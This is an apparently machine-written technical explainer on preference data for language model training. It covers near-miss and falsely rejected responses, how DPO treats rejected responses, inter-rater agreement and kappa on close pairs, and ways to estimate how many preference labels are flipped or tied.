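# When rejected responses are as good as the chosen one: false negatives in preference data

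## What a near-miss rejected response is and when its label is wrong

Developers use preference data to tune language models toward the answers people favor. Each preference pair contains a prompt and two responses, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. The label records which response was preferred but not by how much, so a rejected response may be dangerous nonsense or just as good as the chosen one.

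In HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic released in 2022, one user asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine to get in shape. The chosen reply asks what kind of running interests the user. The rejected reply says sure, and asks what kind of program the user is looking for. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) scored the pair with ten reward models, which are trained on preference pairs to give each response a single quality score. The chosen reply scored higher by 0.0027 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the ten models. In another pair from the same data, a user asks for the singer Demi Lovato's home address, and the reply that supplies an address has the same "rejected" label but scored 9.16 below the chosen refusal.

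The score gap is the difference between the two scores. A pair with almost no gap is a close pair, and its rejected response is a near miss. A near miss that is actually as good as the chosen response, or good enough to accept, is a false negative.

### Where the responses and the label come from

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic recipe, in which a developer samples two responses to each prompt from one fine-tuned model and asks a person which is better. The two responses tend to be similar, and Wang and colleagues report that most pairs made this way show only a weak preference.

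In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues describe how they collected HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with large models, read two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. They could also indicate how strong their preference was. The team discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and treated the rest as binary and equally weighted, with no ties. Some worker must therefore have reported more than the weakest preference between the two running replies.

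When raters must choose one of two responses, a torn rater's answer is recorded the same way as a decisive rater's, as *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out. Raters do report ties when given the option. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, rising to 21.1% when the models are closely matched.

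AI judges now do much of this work. The best-known example is UltraFeedback, a dataset in which four models drawn from a pool of 17 answer each prompt. GPT-4 rates every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) uses the average of the four ratings as the score. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) says that the top-scoring answer usually becomes the chosen response and a random one of the other three becomes the rejected response, so the rejected response is the runner-up one time in three. Pairing the best answer with the worst avoids that, but the judge has to rate every candidate. A reward model can also supply the scores, as in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026).

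Some recipes use no judge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) take the chosen response from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model of the same family. They acknowledge that the smaller model will sometimes write the better answer, so some of the labels will be wrong. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preference data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, include 125,000 pairs built this way from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one, along with 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged.

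### What a score gap means

Most preference training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a score gap into a probability:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

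If the chosen response's true score is 0.1 higher, a new rater would still prefer the rejected response 47.5% of the time. At a gap of 2, that drops to 12%. Among a thousand pairs with a true gap of 0.1, each labeled by one rater, about 475 labels will contradict the scores even if no one was careless. For the running replies, the formula gives a 49.9% chance that a new rater would prefer the rejected one. For the Lovato pair, the chance is about one in 9,500.

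These conversions are only as accurate as the scores. When Bai and colleagues checked their scores against held-out human choices, reward models trained only on helpfulness data matched the formula very well, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. An AI judge's ratings on a ten-point scale are in different units, so the formula does not apply to them directly. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs have a rating gap below 1.0. Close pairs are therefore common, but we can't tell from this figure how often a second rater would reverse them.

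The Bradley–Terry model also gives a preference probability of 50% both when every rater is indifferent and when half the raters firmly prefer one response and half the other.

### Five cases behind one "rejected" label

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts labels into clean, flipped and tied. The tied category includes both pairs of similarly good responses and pairs of similarly bad ones, which someone auditing a dataset will want to separate. An audit also needs categories for pairs that people disagree about and for labels that are correct but easy to read too much into.

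A label is flipped when the rejected response is better than the chosen one. For example, if the prompt asks for 17 × 6, the chosen response might answer 112 and the rejected one 102, which is correct. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) builds pairs like this on purpose. In HH-RLHF, Wang and colleagues found a pair about how to study for a test efficiently in which their ten reward models scored the rejected response 5.86 higher on average. Taken at face value, that means raters would prefer the rejected response 99.7% of the time. This is strong evidence of a flip but not proof, because reward models can also score the worse response much higher. In a hand-written example from Bai and colleagues, the better reply admits to not knowing how US presidential elections work, and the worse one explains them fluently but with subtle errors. Their reward models strongly favored the worse reply.

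When two good responses tie, either could be labeled as chosen. One UltraFeedback prompt asks for a creative replacement for the word "INSERT" in a sentence about adding ideas to a brainstorming session. Both responses pick "INFUSE". The chosen one also changes "to" into "into", which reads better but was not part of the request. Pang and colleagues show that both responses have a score of 8.0, yet one is still labeled as rejected.

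Two bad responses can also tie. If the answers to 17 × 6 are 112 and 92, both are wrong by ten and neither is better. The label is as arbitrary as in the "INFUSE" pair, but it does less damage because nobody wants the model to keep either answer. Whether tied responses are good or bad sometimes depends on the user. Someone happy to talk through their goals would accept either running reply, but neither includes a training plan for someone who wanted one.

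Diverging preferences arise when competent raters want different things and none has made a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, cite a prompt asking whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Careful relabeling can't resolve this pair because it has no right answer. In the two datasets they studied, over 75% of disagreements had to do with factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt.

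Finally, a label can be correct even though the rejected response is usable. Suppose both responses say that 17 × 6 is 102, and the chosen one adds a line of working. The rater was right to prefer it, but the rejected response still gives the user the correct answer.

### A relative label in a loss that can treat it as absolute

In that last case the label means "worse than this one", and nothing more. Whether training respects the limit depends on the loss. The usual choice is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues define its loss, which takes three steps to write out:

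$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad m = \beta\,\big(\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model before training. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is above 1 if training has made response $y$ more likely and below 1 if training has made it less likely. The implicit margin $m$ measures how much more training has raised the probability of the chosen response than that of the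 rejected one, relative to the reference model.

At the start, the margin is 0 and the loss on each pair is 0.693. The loss falls to 0.127 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. The formula doesn't include the score gap, so it applies in the same way to the running pair and the Lovato pair.

Collecting many votes on each pair would fix this. If a share $p$ of raters prefers the chosen response, and the data include every vote, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(p/(1-p))$. That margin is 0.1 when 52.5% prefer the chosen response and about 1.4 when 80% do, and a larger margin would raise the loss. But most pairs have a single label, which looks the same as a unanimous vote. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that a true 80% preference can easily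 appear as 100% in a handful of votes. The policy that best fits those votes gives the rejected response a probability of zero, however strong the penalty for drifting from the reference model, even though the votes only ranked that response below the chosen one.

This result holds at the optimum, and real training stops well short of it. Training still pushes the model in that direction, and Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the rejected response has the dominant influence on the DPO loss.

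Another method, *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), explicitly adopts the absolute reading. It splits each pair into two separate examples, one desirable and one undesirable, so the rejected running reply would count as a bad answer. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Treating rejected responses this way can evidently work on average, but we can learn little about close pairs from an average over all pairs.

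There is also evidence that a model can learn from the label which direction to move in, rather than to avoid the rejected response. Geng and colleagues took a model that wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response and trained it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two. The count rose to 81.1, although copying the chosen responses would have lowered it. With the labels reversed, it dropped to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it barely changed, to 6.1. Nothing was wrong with the two-heading responses, and three headings were never the goal. The result covers only one stylistic feature and may not hold for quality in general, but it suggests that a small difference matters most when it runs the same way across many pairs.

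### Strict and loose false negatives

A rejected response is a false negative in the strict sense if it is at least as good as the chosen one, and in the loose sense if it is acceptable, even if the chosen one is better.

| Case | Strict (equal or better) | Loose (acceptable) |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped label | Yes | Only if the better response is good enough |
| Tie, both good | Yes | Yes |
| Tie, both bad | Yes | No |
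| Diverging preferences | For the raters who prefer it | Usually |
| Correct label, acceptable response | No | Yes |

The word "usually" allows for exceptions like one in Zhang and colleagues, where a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some and the other says there are none. Raters disagree on which is better, but those who prefer the second may consider the first unacceptable rather than just less appealing.

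The strict reading includes ties between two bad responses, which the loose reading excludes, while only the loose reading includes a slightly worse but usable response. The strict reading fits a reward model better, because a reward model has to get the order right. The loose reading is safer for a loss that can push the rejected response's probability toward zero, because it covers the answers worth keeping. The noise rate, the share of labels that are flipped, is narrower than either reading and covers only the first row of the table.

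A filter can apply both a relative and an absolute test. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* requires a minimum gap between the two reward scores and also requires the rejected response to have definite flaws. The running example would fail the first test at any sensible threshold. It would probably fail the second too, because it is hard to name a flaw in the rejected reply that the chosen one does not share.

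## Measuring whether people agree on close pairs

The tiny gap between the two running replies came from reward models. To learn whether people also see the replies as equal, a developer has to ask several people and keep every answer. Few public datasets allow this. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined four and could use only two. One of the others, PRISM, had only one participant rate each conversation. The other, the main release of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, contains combined scores with no record of who gave the ratings.

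### What to ask raters

1. Show each pair to at least three people who work independently, because two people who disagree leave no majority. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on the company's language model, describes a majority vote of three or more for its tool-use preferences.
2. Ask how much better the preferred response is, for example slightly better, better or much better.
3. Give raters a way to report a tie, and a separate way to report that both responses are bad.
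4. Show some pairs to the same person twice, well apart and with the responses in the opposite order.
5. Store every individual answer with an anonymous rater ID. An average can't show whether three people were lukewarm or two were keen and one objected.

The order of the responses seems to matter most when they are close in quality. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had three to five people compare each pair of HelpSteer2 responses. The combined verdict favored the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Of that 5.1-point gap, 3.7 points came from "slightly better" verdicts. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, so repeating the comparisons with the order swapped would help show whether the gap comes from order or quality.

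### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same answer. It includes matches that would happen by luck, which are common when there are only two or three options. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs:

| | Rater 2: A better | Rater 2: tie | Rater 2: B better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A better | 30 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
| Rater 1: tie | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
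| Rater 1: B better | 4 | 6 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 68 pairs. If both had kept the same totals but answered at random, they would have agreed on 16 + 4 + 16 = 36. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over luck the raters achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.68 - 0.36}{1 - 0.36} = 0.50$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

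Plain kappa treats "A better" against "tie" as just as bad as "A better" against "B better". Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. With quadratic weights, the penalty $w_{ij}$ is the square of the number of steps between answers $i$ and $j$, so it is 1 when one rater says "tie" and the other picks a winner, and 4 when they pick opposite winners:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}} = 1 - \frac{24 \times 1 + 8 \times 4}{32 \times 1 + 32 \times 4} = 0.65$$

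$O_{ij}$ is the number of pairs in each cell of the table, and $E_{ij}$ is the number that luck would put there.

Suppose a third person had sorted the pairs beforehand and called 48 of them close. On those 48, the two raters both chose A six times, both chose B six times and both said "tie" eight times. On another 20, one said "tie" and the other picked a winner, and on the last eight they picked opposite winners. The other 52 pairs make up the rest of the table.

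| Pairs | Number | Same answer | Opposite winners | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 68% | 8% | 0.65 |
| Clear | 52 | 92% | 0% | 0.96 |
| Close | 48 | 42% | 17% | 0.13 |

These raters agree barely more often than chance on the close pairs, even though their overall kappa is a respectable 0.65. An audit of close pairs therefore needs a kappa computed on those pairs alone. It also needs an independent way to decide which pairs are close, because sorting them by the two raters' own answers would predetermine how much the raters appear to agree.

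Weighted kappa can also penalize raters no more for picking opposite winners on a close pair than for disagreeing about how much better the same winner is. On the scale in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, −1 means the first response is slightly better and +1 means the second is. These ratings are two points apart, but so are +1 and +3, which both favor the second response. It is therefore worth reporting, alongside kappa, how often raters pick opposite winners.

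### Agreement rates since 2022

Early reports gave raw agreement rates. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI reported that the labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If we treat both as two-way choices with each side equally likely, chance agreement is 50%, and the figures correspond to kappas of about 0.26 and 0.45. Both figures combine close pairs with clear ones.

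The disagreement behind such numbers can mean that annotators prefer opposite responses or that only one side sees a difference, and a tie option separates the two cases. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) gave the same 209 pairs to a group of trained in-house experts and a group of external annotators from the general public. Each group could call the first response better, the same or worse. The groups gave the same answer on 70% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about six points, and picked opposite winners on only 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining 25.5%, one group picked a winner and the other saw no difference. Without the "same" option, each of those pairs would have counted as either a match or a reversal, depending on how the undecided group guessed.

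People often choose a tie when they have the option. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, count ties in 29.4% of a public set of Chatbot Arena conversations, well above the 11.4% median across pairs of models reported earlier. The 29.4% is a share of all conversations in the set, whereas the median counts each pair of models once. Arena voters can also answer that both responses are bad, and a count of ties may or may not include those votes.

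Published kappas are hard to compare because some are calculated from raw answers and others from what remains after cleaning. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the raw answers had a weighted kappa of 0.489. The team then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it again, to 0.878. This filtering increased kappa without making the raters more reliable. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 0.890 for a larger successor dataset, after the same selection of three answers and the same cut for wide disagreement. Kappa for newly collected labels will probably be closer to the raw figure.

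### Why raters diverge in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Zhang and colleagues studied why people disagreed in two datasets drawn mainly from real users' requests. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four people compared each pair and could call either response slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted each person's two scores into a preference, counting a difference of 1 as slight and 2 or more as significant. They used all 12,000 pairs, including those that the public release omits because of high disagreement.

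A pair counted as diverging if the raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

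The definition leaves out most near-ties. If four people split two and two over the running replies, each calling their favorite slightly better, the pair would not count as diverging. The 39% therefore measures the share of contested pairs and is not an estimate of the share of close ones.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* allows a rough count of the pairs this definition misses. Its scale has no zero, and its filter keeps only pairs whose three closest ratings lie within two points of each other. Three such ratings can average near zero only if all of them are "slightly better" and one favors a different response from the other two. The 22% of pairs that the team dropped for a zero average are therefore close pairs where people disagreed about which response was better. The equivalent share in HelpSteer3-Preference is much smaller. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized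 Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, count 38,459 training pairs before removing such ties and 36,299 after, a drop of 5.6%.

To find out why raters diverge, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

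| Cause | What the raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is nicer | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
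| Safety | Whether the advice is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt the task or decline as unable | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer a risky request | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether there is a mistake, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the three researchers agreed only moderately when naming the causes (kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2). Still, length is the most common cause in both datasets, and errors are present in only a minority of cases. Disagreements over errors are also the only ones that a more careful rater could settle by checking. Instructions could settle some of the others, for instance by telling raters how long an answer should be, but the labels would then reflect the developer's preference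 about length.

Agreement also depends on how the question is asked. HelpSteer2's raters first scored the two responses separately and then compared them directly. Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.389 for the separate scores, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found 0.489 for the direct comparisons. The scales differ, so this is only suggestive, but an experiment with paintings had a similar result. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by both methods, with five experts for each type of painting. They converted the separate scores into comparisons so that both methods had the same three possible answers. Kappa, in a version for more than two raters, was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the scores.

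### Experts against crowdworkers

In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each pair, which let Jha compare the groups pair by pair. The two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs, so a "majority expert label" often depends on a tie-breaking rule. Jha avoided this by using only the 2,885 pairs (27.6% of the total) on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other.

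Even there, the two groups gave different answers on 23.6% of pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. Results were similar in a second dataset, MT-Bench, where its authors and the experts they recruited differed on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and picked opposite winners on 8.5%. These are easy cases because each group was internally unanimous. On the full MultiPref data, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule for breaking ties, so an audit that doesn't state its rule could report almost any figure in that range.

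Jha also checked whether the groups differ more when the two models behind a pair are closely matched, and found that they don't. The groups differed on 48.1% of pairs from the most closely matched models, 50.3% of pairs in the middle and 51.4% of pairs from the models furthest apart. This does not contradict the idea that people disagree more about close pairs, because the gap here is between models, and a strong model can still write a poor answer to a particular prompt. So an auditor looking for close pairs has to measure the gap between the two responses.

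Both groups ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order. Differences on individual pairs can cancel out in a win rate because it averages over thousands of pairs. Preference training uses each label separately, so the differences do not cancel out in this way, although Jha did not test this by training a reward model.

How often an AI judge agrees with people also depends on who the raters are. Jha found that three open-weight judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Yan and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4, which agreed with their experts on 64% of 85 pairs and with the external annotators on 44%. They had chosen those pairs mostly because the two groups disagreed on them. Because the judges and samples were so different, we can't tell from these results which group AI judges resemble in general.

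### Raters who contradict themselves

Some disagreement between people arises because each person is inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues showed each of their experts 30 pairs of paintings twice, with at least ten other pairs in between. Experts gave the same answer both times for 78.3% to 93.3% of the pairs, depending on the expert. Two people with identical tastes but this much inconsistency would still disagree fairly often.

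Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same problem in two datasets that use rating scales of about 100 points. PRISM has scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms has ratings of how harmful a prompt is. The team compared the scores each person gave to similar items and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. Scores were inconsistent in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). One PRISM participant scored the same stock reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

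Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. These raters judged the harm of single prompts, so the share of preference labels that would flip could be higher or lower. The result still shows that inconsistent raters don't simply cancel one another out. Raters with above-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the others did.

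A filter for consistency may partly select people who find everything harmful, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 will rarely differ from their own earlier score by 15 points. The consistent raters were therefore not necessarily right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters leads to better reward models. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it when hiring and has to include repeated items to detect it.

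### Agreement and accuracy by stated strength

If raters say how strong their preference is, a developer can check whether weak preferences are less reliable. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023, with a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. On Meta's helpfulness data, its helpfulness reward model matched about 81% of labels at the top of the scale and about 55% at the bottom.

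Some of that fall in accuracy comes from the labels, since a single label on a very close pair is nearly random even when the scores are exactly right. We should therefore expect low accuracy on weak preferences. A reward model that scored 90% on them would probably have learned a habit of the raters, such as preferring longer answers.

Khorasani and colleagues tested label reliability more directly with HelpSteer3-Preference. They hid one rater's answer, kept the cases where the other raters agreed on a winner, and checked whether the hidden answer matched. When the other raters' preference was weak, averaging 1 to 1.5 on the three-point strength scale, the hidden answer matched 96.35% of the time. When the average was above 1.5, it matched 100% of the time.

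Those rates are much too high to use as estimates for new data, because the dataset's filter produces most of them. It removes any pair whose three closest answers span more than two points. If the two visible raters both say "better" (2), a third who slightly prefers the other response (−1) is three points away, so the filter removes the pair. A dissenting answer can remain only if both visible raters said "slightly better". The filter therefore guaranteed the 100%, and the 96.35% was measured after it had removed the sharper disagreements. The direction of the result is still informative, because all the remaining disagreement is among the weakest preferences.

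Strength labels also depend on who the annotators are and what they are comparing. In HelpSteer3-Preference, most general, science and coding pairs have verdicts of "better" one way or the other, while the multilingual pairs cluster around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which labeled the first three groups, may train its annotators to give firmer answers than Translated, which labeled the fourth, but verdicts also cluster around zero in HelpSteer2-Preference, which Scale AI labeled too. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, but the coding prompts came from there as well, and their verdicts are firm. Until someone separates these effects, comparing "slightly better" labels within one project is safer than comparing them across projects.

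Agreement among raters can serve as a measure of preference strength. *ResponseRank* (2025) used it to train a reward model on MultiPref, and the model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, than one trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry method. The time raters took to answer was not a useful measure, possibly because they also had to fill in reasons and other ratings before moving on.

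### Whether to let raters answer "tie"

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) makes a theoretical case for a tie option, arguing that if people see some pairs as ties, a reward model trained on forced choices will misestimate how strong their preferences are.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out the tie option to discourage fence-sitting and make raters look closely at small differences. Their data partly support this decision. Raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose two responses had the same helpfulness score, and treating every equal score as a tie would have discarded those preferences. In the other 54.5%, the forced choices did not produce a consistent winner, so a dataset with one rater per pair would have recorded an arbitrary one.

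Heavy use of ties can also be a warning sign. In the study of paintings, Zhao and colleagues found that some experts never declared a tie, while others did so in up to 25.7% of comparisons. Experts who declared more ties agreed less with the group's overall ranking, which the team takes to mean that too many ties hide real differences. The evidence is thin because it is a correlation among 15 people judging art. The correlation may also partly result from the method, since each tie leaves less information for building that expert's own ranking.

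Whether raters need a way to report a tie depends largely on how many people see each pair. With three or more raters, a forced choice loses little information, because a tie shows up as a split among weak preferences, as it did in 22% of *HelpSteer2-Preference*. A single rater needs some way to report that the difference is negligible. Asking for a winner first and then whether the difference matters records both, and the lowest step of Llama 2's scale worked in much the same way. Both designs still need a separate option for two bad responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* included the option "neither response is valid" so that raters didn't have to pick a winner between two useless answers.

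Developers can use ties in training. In the final stage of training its reward model, Cohere gave carefully checked ties a target of 0.5, meaning that the two responses are equally likely to win. Other carefully checked pairs got 0.999, and some of the remaining targets were based on how strongly people preferred one response.

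## Estimating how many close pairs are mislabeled

The quickest estimate comes straight from an agreement rate. Suppose every pair has a better response, each rater picks the wrong one with probability $e$, and the raters' mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

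The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers gives an error rate of about 16%. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers gives about 25% if both groups make mistakes equally often. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would be wrong on 37% of pairs.

### Why one error rate misleads

The formula assumes that no pairs are ties. Suppose instead that 40% of pairs are ties and raters choose at random on each. Two raters will agree on half of the ties, which accounts for 20 percentage points of the 72.6% agreement. The other 52.6 points must come from the remaining 60% of pairs, so raters agree on 88% of those and their error rate there is only about 7%.

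Every row of this table produces 72.6% agreement:

| Share of pairs that are ties | Error rate on the other pairs | Flipped labels, as a share of all pairs | Pairs whose rejected response is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| 40% | 7% | 4% | 44% |
| 55% | 0% | 0% | 55% |

With 40% ties, the simple estimate of 16% is four times the true share of flipped labels but only about a third of the share of false negatives in the strict sense. The estimate would be wrong for both a developer who wants to train a reward model and one who wants to avoid training against good answers.

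Adding a third rater doesn't help tell the rows apart if raters have to pick a winner. Three votes can only split 3–0 or 2–1, and the agreement rate alone determines how often each happens, so the predicted share of unanimous votes is 59% in all four rows. A fourth rater would help slightly, because the predicted share of even splits is 16% in the 40% row and 11% in the 0% row. Letting raters declare a tie takes much less labeling to tell the rows apart.

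Shared mistakes distort the estimate in the other direction, because raters who make the same mistake still agree. If all raters choose the worse answer in 10% of pairs, perhaps because it is fluent and sounds confident, the same 72.6% agreement implies that about 27% of labels are wrong.

Even without exact ties, the chance of an error depends on the pair. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, a method for training on noisy preferences, distinguish a constant flip rate from one that rises as the true score gap shrinks:

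$$\eta = 1 - \sigma(\alpha\,\Delta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the probability of a flipped label, $\Delta$ is how much better the better response is, and $\alpha$ measures how reliably raters notice the difference. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the flip rate from 12% to 27% when $\Delta$ is 2, but only from 47.5% to 48.8% when $\Delta$ is 0.1. More careful raters would therefore mislabel far fewer clear pairs but only slightly fewer close ones. We also can't infer much about the error rate on close pairs from a dataset's average error rate.

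### Ten reward models as a second opinion

Wang and colleagues, whose ten reward models scored the running replies, wanted to find the doubtful labels as well as count them. They set aside a tenth of HH-RLHF's 170,000 comparisons for validation. They trained each reward model from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same data in a different random order. For every pair, they recorded the mean and standard deviation of the ten score gaps.

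The mean gap was below zero on about 25% of the training pairs, so on average the models preferred the response that the rater had rejected. The standard deviation was stable in the middle of the range and rose at both ends, so the models disagreed more about the size of the gap on pairs with apparently flipped labels than on ordinary pairs.

To check the scores against another judge, the team sorted the validation pairs by mean gap, split them into groups of 500, and had GPT-4 label each pair. GPT-4 matched 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the highest gaps, 54.4% in the group near zero, where random guessing would match about 50%, and 16.4% in the group with the most negative gaps.

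The team then sorted the training data in the same way, split it into tenths, and trained a reward model from scratch on each tenth. Models trained on the bottom two tenths did worse than random guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two were right about half the time, and those trained on the remaining six were useful. The top tenth did not produce the best model, apparently because its pairs are so easy that a model can separate them by superficial patterns.

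Reversing the labels in the bottom two tenths of pairs turned them into useful training data. Soft labels also limited the damage from the lowest tenth. A soft label moves part of the training target from the chosen response to the rejected one, so training pushes the model less toward certainty. Soft labels also helped at the top of the range, where they kept the training loss from collapsing to zero, but they had almost no effect on the tenth between 30% and 40%, where the two responses score nearly the same. Both corrections worked on pairs with large score gaps, while close pairs gained little because their labels carry little information in either direction.

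### Checking the vote

The match between the reward models' 25% and the error rate calculated from the 63% agreement is probably a coincidence, even though both concern HH-RLHF. The agreement calculation assumes that there are no ties, while the 25% includes pairs whose mean gap is just below zero and could as easily have been just above it.

A bigger concern is that the reward models were trained on the labels they were used to check. A model that memorized every label would never flag one as flipped, so the training-set count may be too low. The comparison with GPT-4 avoids this problem because it used pairs held out from training, but it does not correct for systematic labeling errors. If crowdworkers often preferred a confident wrong answer, all ten models would learn to score such answers higher, and training them on the data in different orders would not make their errors independent.

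The 16.4% figure also covers only the most extreme pairs, since 500 pairs are about 3% of the validation set. If the labels' agreement with GPT-4 rose linearly from 16.4% to 54.4% as the gap approached zero, about 65% of the labels with a negative gap, or 16% of all labels, would mismatch GPT-4's judgments. Some of these mismatches would be ties rather than flipped labels.

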